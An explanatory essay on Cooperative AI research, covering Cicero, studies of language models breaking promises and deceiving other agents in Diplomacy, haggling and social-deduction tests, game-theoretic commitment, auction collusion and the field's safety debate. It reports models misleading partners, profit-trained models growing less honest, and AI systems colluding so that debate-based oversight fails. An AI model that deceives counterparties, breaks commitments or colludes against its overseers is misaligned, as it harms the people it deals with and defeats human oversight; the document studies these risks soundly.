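In late 2022, Meta also published Cicero, a Diplomacy agent that negotiated with people in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero combines a planner with a language model. The planner predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversation, then selects a move for Cicero and a move to seek from its partner. The language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, writes a message that fits this plan, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical or reveal too much.

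Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people who didn't know they were facing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues call its dialogue largely honest because its messages matched the move it planned at the time. But Cicero revised its plan after every message and could end up making a different move. It also didn't account for how a message might affect a relationship later in the game, and those later effects are what make a reputation valuable.

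Later systems need less special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) mention Richelieu, which improves through self-play, and DipLLM, which needs little training on the game. They also cite an analysis that attributed Cicero's wins mainly to better strategy rather than better communication. Their own software lets ordinary language models play the full game with no extra training.

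Some of Bachrach's recent work tries to make language models better strategists. In 2025, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, including Bachrach, showed that models left to choose their own moves can play badly and are easy to exploit. To address this, they had the model simulate how the game would go and revise its choice. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) treats a conversation as a game in which the moves are ways of speaking, and uses a solver, a program that computes equilibria, to choose the model's move. This improved the model's messages in three kinds of dialogue. The solver needs a payoff for each outcome, which someone has to supply in a real negotiation.

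*Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies in Games* (2025), by Bachrach and colleagues, applies the idea behind the Diplomacy training to programs instead of neural networks. A language model writes bots that play a game. In each round, the software computes an equilibrium mixture of the existing bots, and the model writes a new bot to play against that mixture. A few rounds produced strong bots. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), from Google DeepMind, generalises the method. But the 2025 demonstration used checkers, a two-player zero-sum game, so it did not test whether the bots could form alliances or keep agreements.

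The strategy auctions mentioned earlier use economic ideas to divide up work. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, agents also refine their bids using a shared record of past auctions. Compared with giving every task to the largest agent, the auctions reduced the use of that agent by 52%, cut total cost by 35%, and raised the success rate. But if the bidders belonged to competing firms, each would have a reason to oversell its plan.

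### Whether language models keep their word

Language models break promises far more often than the Learned Deviator did. Duffy and colleagues tracked four models from 2025 over eight Diplomacy games each and found that they broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. The models most often broke promises to support another player's units or join an attack, and broke promises to stay neutral much less often. The figures include some incompetence as well as betrayal, because a failure to act counted as a breach and the game rejected 6–14% of the orders that models gave in the same software. Another language model identified the promises and judged whether the player had kept them.

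Newer models differ widely in how often they deceive other agents. In *Four Bridges* (November 2026), one agent knows which room is deadly and the others don't. As the informed agent, GPT-5.6 Terra behaved deceptively in 6% of runs, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run. The two Claude models usually proposed the deadly room to another agent, while Grok mostly kept quiet or went along with a plan that would send someone there.

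In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that nine models departed from announced moves in 56.6% of scenarios across six simple games. These broken promises weren't necessarily harmful. The researchers had assigned the announcements, the games lasted one round, and breaking a promise carried no penalty. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too, but a model might well treat its own promises differently.

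In *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents played repeated games and announced their own moves in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its commitments in one game and 61.9% in another. When agents broke their word, their private plans usually showed that they had intended to. Yet in a game where five Llama agents shared a bill, they announced that they would order expensive meals but nearly always ordered cheap ones, which left them all better off.

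Contracts are a closer parallel to the Diplomacy work. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models often broke contracts with cooperative partners, even as the chance that the terms could be met rose from 55% to 95%. Yet they retaliated in at least 89.5% of the games in which the other side broke the contract first. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) examines whether the form of the contract matters, comparing natural language with more formal versions, including executable code that checks the terms.

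The clearest evidence on training comes from *Used Car Salesbots?*, in which Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over goods such as rice and soap. Each side had a price limit, and in some trials only one side knew both limits. The informed agents routinely misled their partners but got the worse deal. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles and only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took 70% of the available gain.

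The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. Training it as buyer or seller moved the price in its favour by 35–47% of the available gain and lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72 points on a 0–4 scale. In one case, the trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals and the two sides' combined gain fell.

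These results come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, but they fit the Diplomacy findings. The Learned Deviator was also tuned only to win, but it kept nearly all its contracts because the other players could punish it later in the game. The haggling agents never met again, so a lie could not hurt them in later deals.

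## What Cooperative AI proposes and whether it makes AI safer

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed Cooperative AI as a single research field for studying broken promises and other obstacles to cooperation. Bachrach and his seven co-authors defined the field by its aim, improving joint welfare, because a looser definition would soon become hard to tell apart from "trustworthy" or "beneficial" AI.

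### The agenda

Dafoe and colleagues divide the skills that cooperation requires into four groups, which they illustrate with traffic:

- **Understanding** means predicting what others will do from what they know and want. A self-driving car needs to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
- **Communication** includes reading a police officer's wave and warning the cars behind about debris.
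- **Commitment** means making promises or threats believable. A driver might let another car cross its lane only if that car can promise to keep moving.
- **Institutions** are the norms and rules that shape everyone's choices, such as a charge for driving at busy times.

The contracts in the Diplomacy experiments are a form of commitment. The agenda mentions the Shapley value as a fair way to share rewards in its discussion of institutions. It also cites a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions, which changes the game, is harder and more important than playing a given game well.

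The paper argues that machine learning had paid too much attention to pure conflict. The field's most famous successes with more than one player, in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, came in games where the players have no reason to cooperate. These games are easier to study because an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, and a standard method can compute it quickly. But games of pure conflict are rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes, and nearly all involve some common interest.

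Dafoe and colleagues also used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers by subject, then counted citations. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. Keywords are a rough guide, but the figures support the claim that machine learning researchers focused more on conflict than researchers in neighbouring fields did. They don't show that machine learning researchers neglected everything else, since even 15% is a small minority.

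The agenda separates vertical from horizontal coordination. Suppose a landlord and a tenant each send an AI assistant to negotiate the rent. Getting each assistant to do what its own client wants is a vertical problem, while getting the two sides to a good deal is a horizontal one, because it involves two principals, the people the assistants act for. Cooperative AI is mainly about horizontal problems and takes agents' basic preferences as given, so it leaves out most of alignment, the effort to give AI systems the preferences people intend. Dafoe and colleagues see the two fields as complementary. But an agent with harmful aims would also benefit from learning to find partners and make believable promises, so progress on horizontal problems alone could make a badly aligned system more dangerous.

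### The workshop, the *Nature* comment and the Foundation

Dafoe and colleagues prepared the paper for a December 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop's page, *Cooperative AI*, lists Bachrach among the nine organisers. According to the schedule, he gave the welcome with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and later took questions on the agenda with Dafoe and Thore Graepel.

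In May 2021, Bachrach was second of six authors on a comment in *Nature* that brought the idea to a wider audience. They argued that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms deal with billions of people but understand little about them (University of Waterloo, *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature*, 2021). They called for more research on cooperative games, social norms and tools that help people work together. *Cooperative AI*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of self-driving cars, which were getting good at handling the physical world but were still novices at coordinating with other cars and pedestrians.

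The comment also predicted that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. This has proved only partly right. Ordinary language models have picked up much of the skill without special training, and can now negotiate in English and play full Diplomacy. But they often break their promises, so they are not reliable partners.

The comment announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that started with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The foundation lists all five of Bachrach's co-authors on the comment as trustees or advisers, but not Bachrach. He has no known statements on AI risk or governance outside his joint papers.

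### How commitment can help or harm

Two standard games show how the same skill can serve cooperation or coercion. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure as the traders' game. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The table uses the payoffs from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and lists A's payoff first. Giving way means cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma and swerving in Chicken.

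| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| **Both give way** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Only A gives way** | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Only B gives way** | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| **Neither gives way** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players normally defect and get 0. Suppose A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does. B now gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so both cooperate and get 1.

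In Chicken, A can commit to driving straight whatever B does. B then gets 0.5 by swerving and 0 by crashing, so B swerves and A gets 1.5. This makes both better off if they would otherwise have crashed, but if both would have swerved, A gains 0.5 and B loses 0.5. Without commitments, the game also has an equilibrium in which each driver swerves half the time and gets 0.75 on average. Compared with that, A's commitment raises their combined payoff from 1.5 to 2 but lowers B's by 0.25. If both drivers commit to driving straight, they crash.

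A could instead promise to swerve if, and only if, B does. Both would then swerve and get 1, but a selfish A would prefer 1.5. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments requiring everyone's consent, such as contracts, may favour cooperation more than commitments one side can make alone.

People usually need a court or a reputation to make a conditional promise believable. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes how AI agents could instead let each other read their code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then any difference in the code would end the cooperation. A more robust program cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move.

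When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. At each level, the program has a 1% chance of cooperating outright, which ends the chain, so the chain has 100 levels on average. The cooperation at the end then passes back up through every level. In the traders' game, a program that always broke its promises would average 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03 against this one, while a program that kept them would get at least 3. Each side still has to be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run. Readable code could make threats believable too.

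### Collusion and coercion

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge three possible downsides. Cooperation can harm those it excludes, as when criminals use reputation systems on the dark web or firms fix prices. Research on cooperation can also produce coercive skills as a by-product. For instance, an agent that learns which messages others believe also learns how to deceive them. Finally, cooperation often depends on coercion, so it may be hard to train agents in one without the other. The Diplomacy agents, for example, kept to their contracts because of the threat of sanctions.

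A decade earlier, in *Collusion in VCG Path Procurement Auctions*, Bachrach, Key and Zadimoghaddam had studied collusion in auctions where a buyer needs a route through a network whose links belong to different sellers. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction picks the cheapest route and pays each seller on it the highest price that seller could have asked and still won. A seller acting alone therefore has no reason to lie about its costs.

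Suppose A and B each own half of a route, each half costs 1, and C owns a direct link that costs 5. If all three report their true costs, the A–B route wins. With B asking for 1, A could have asked for up to 4 before C became cheaper, and the same is true for B, so each gets 4. If A and B both claim a cost of 0, each gets 5. If C joins the scheme and asks for 100, A and B get 100 each and can pay C for its help. Bachrach and colleagues showed that colluders can in some cases extract any amount the buyer is willing to offer.

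The colluders still have to share the money, and in some cases the core of their game is empty, so no split is stable. Working out how much a group could gain is also computationally hard in general. In a later overview, Bachrach, Zadimoghaddam and Key (2011) assume that colluders can make binding agreements and know the other bidders' valuations, though they acknowledge that real bidders are much less certain. AI agents that were better at communicating and making commitments would come closer to these assumptions.

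Kudva and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information*, note that VCG auctions are still highly vulnerable to collusion. The fully collusion-proof alternative, posting fixed prices, can't guarantee that the goods go even roughly to the buyers who value them most. Kudva and Aswani's own designs use extra information to get good results when some bidders collude.

### Would better cooperation benefit everyone?

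Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless propose, as a starting point, the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial". Under this hypothesis, large and widespread increases in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall.

One argument is that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is only a side effect. If the skills are widespread, the direct gains should often outweigh the harm. But the definition puts no limit on the harm. Suppose five customers each want one unit of a product that costs $1 to make, and value it at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2. If competition pushes the price down to $1, the customers gain $25 in total. A cartel would charge $6, sell three units and make $15, leaving the customers a gain of $6. The customers lose $19 as a result, which is more than the $15 the sellers gain.

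The best reply is that the hypothesis is about skills that everyone acquires, so the customers could use them to form a buyers' group or campaign for a competition law. But the skills don't help people who can't take part in the bargaining, such as future generations.

The paper also argues that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out. If two chess rivals both take lessons, neither gains much advantage, whereas two people who get better at cooperating both benefit. Even destructive abilities may cancel out through deterrence, as nuclear weapons have made states that own them more careful with each other. But in the game of Chicken, two drivers who both learn to commit to going straight may crash. And when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both buyer and seller, the two sides' combined gain fell, so bargaining skill did not cancel out there either.

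Deterrence also requires that each side can strike back. According to a summary in Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* of work by Waqar Zaidi and colleagues on nuclear history, the advantage from advanced AI might keep growing, whereas the nuclear advantage levelled off once states could retaliate after an attack. In the argument's favour, the ability to retaliate led the Diplomacy agents to keep nearly all their contracts. Dafoe and colleagues also say their claim applies best to skills that transfer wealth without destroying anything.

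Their last argument is that history suggests large cooperative structures tend to do better than small, rivalrous ones, since single cells combined into animals, and tribes into cities and states. But elsewhere in the paper they suggest that competition between groups plausibly drove these changes. Groups may therefore have succeeded by cooperating internally in order to defeat others, and a successful state is not always good for the people in it. A fair reply is that larger groups leave fewer outsiders to harm, and that states now trade with countries they could once have tried to conquer. Even so, the trend is weak evidence of how much damage the rivalry does along the way.

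### The dispute over safety

The main argument for treating this work as safety research is that well-behaved agents can do badly together. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two AI agents that each provide part of a service. Each agent chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. Both agents receive a payoff equal to the quality of the service. The agent that chose the lower quality also gets a bonus of 4, or each gets 2 if they tie.

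If both choose 7, each gets 9. If one drops to 6, it gets 10, and the other's best response is to drop to 5. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives them 2 each and makes the service worthless. With a bonus of 4 on a scale of 0 to 7, these agents are not very well aligned with their users, but the result is the same on a scale of 0 to 700, where the bonus is trivial.

Repeated dealings can prevent such a collapse, but Conitzer and Oesterheld consider this a brittle solution. They describe a model in which news of a betrayal spreads through a social network. As conditions gradually change, the group can switch suddenly from full cooperation to none. They also cite the 2010 "flash crash", when the Dow Jones share index fell about 9% in a very short time and high-frequency trading programs played a major role.

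Shah, who works at DeepMind but was giving a personal view, sees three ways in which Cooperative AI could reduce catastrophic risk. It could help AI systems avoid conflicts and failed bargains with each other, make them easier to align with people, and help people cooperate on problems such as pandemics and nuclear war. He is most hopeful about the last. He is less sure that multi-agent reinforcement learning, the method behind much of Bachrach's DeepMind work, is the best route. He suggests that it might be better to train a large language model and then fine-tune it to cooperate using human judgements. Today's models are mostly trained in this general way, but the deception in the Four Bridges tests shows that it has not made them dependable.

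In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch (2020) scored research areas by how much they help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Critch agrees that aligning one system with one user is not enough. He calculates that an operation repeated a million times must be about 99.99994% safe each time for us to be even 55% sure that it never ends in disaster. But he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 out of 10. He gave 7 to computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can help groups make decisions, and 8 to interpretability, which makes AI systems' reasoning easier to inspect.

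He objects to multi-agent reinforcement learning because he thinks its most likely use is to help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He thinks the most useful projects teach separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since this could prevent destructive conflicts. But even these projects might help machines cooperate at people's expense and gradually replace them. He also expected the field to grow without encouragement, and predicted that it would not be neglected at all by 2030.

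Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, and they depend on his forecast that companies will learn to align individual systems and then sell them widely. Events would then move too fast for people to follow, and society would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. Bachrach's Diplomacy agents belong to the area Critch rated 2, and his use of voting theory to rank AI agents belongs to the area Critch rated 7.

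Collusion between AI systems is a particular problem for oversight because, as Conitzer and Oesterheld point out, some safety methods rely on competition between the systems. In one proposal, debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question so that each exposes the other's errors to a human judge. If the debaters cooperate, the judge loses that protection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists three main ways in which groups of AI agents can fail: conflict, miscoordination (agents with compatible goals still fail to work together), and collusion. Better cooperative skills should reduce the first two but could make collusion worse.

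The Cooperative AI Foundation responds by favouring research that advances cooperation more than it advances deception or coercion. This aim is sensible but hard to apply to a skill like commitment. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversation may be a safer skill to develop, since an agent can ignore messages that don't help it. The lies in the haggling experiments give some reason to doubt this.

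So far, most of the evidence comes from tests. The Cooperative AI Foundation says in its June 2026 *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* that most groups of agents still work for a single person or organisation, though agents with different owners are beginning to interact. The call offers grants of up to $1 million for realistic test environments, studies of how networks of agents fail, stronger systems for identity, reputation and commitment, and ways to monitor and control agents in use. These priorities are closer to Critch's than to the 2020 agenda's, since none is mainly about training agents to negotiate better.
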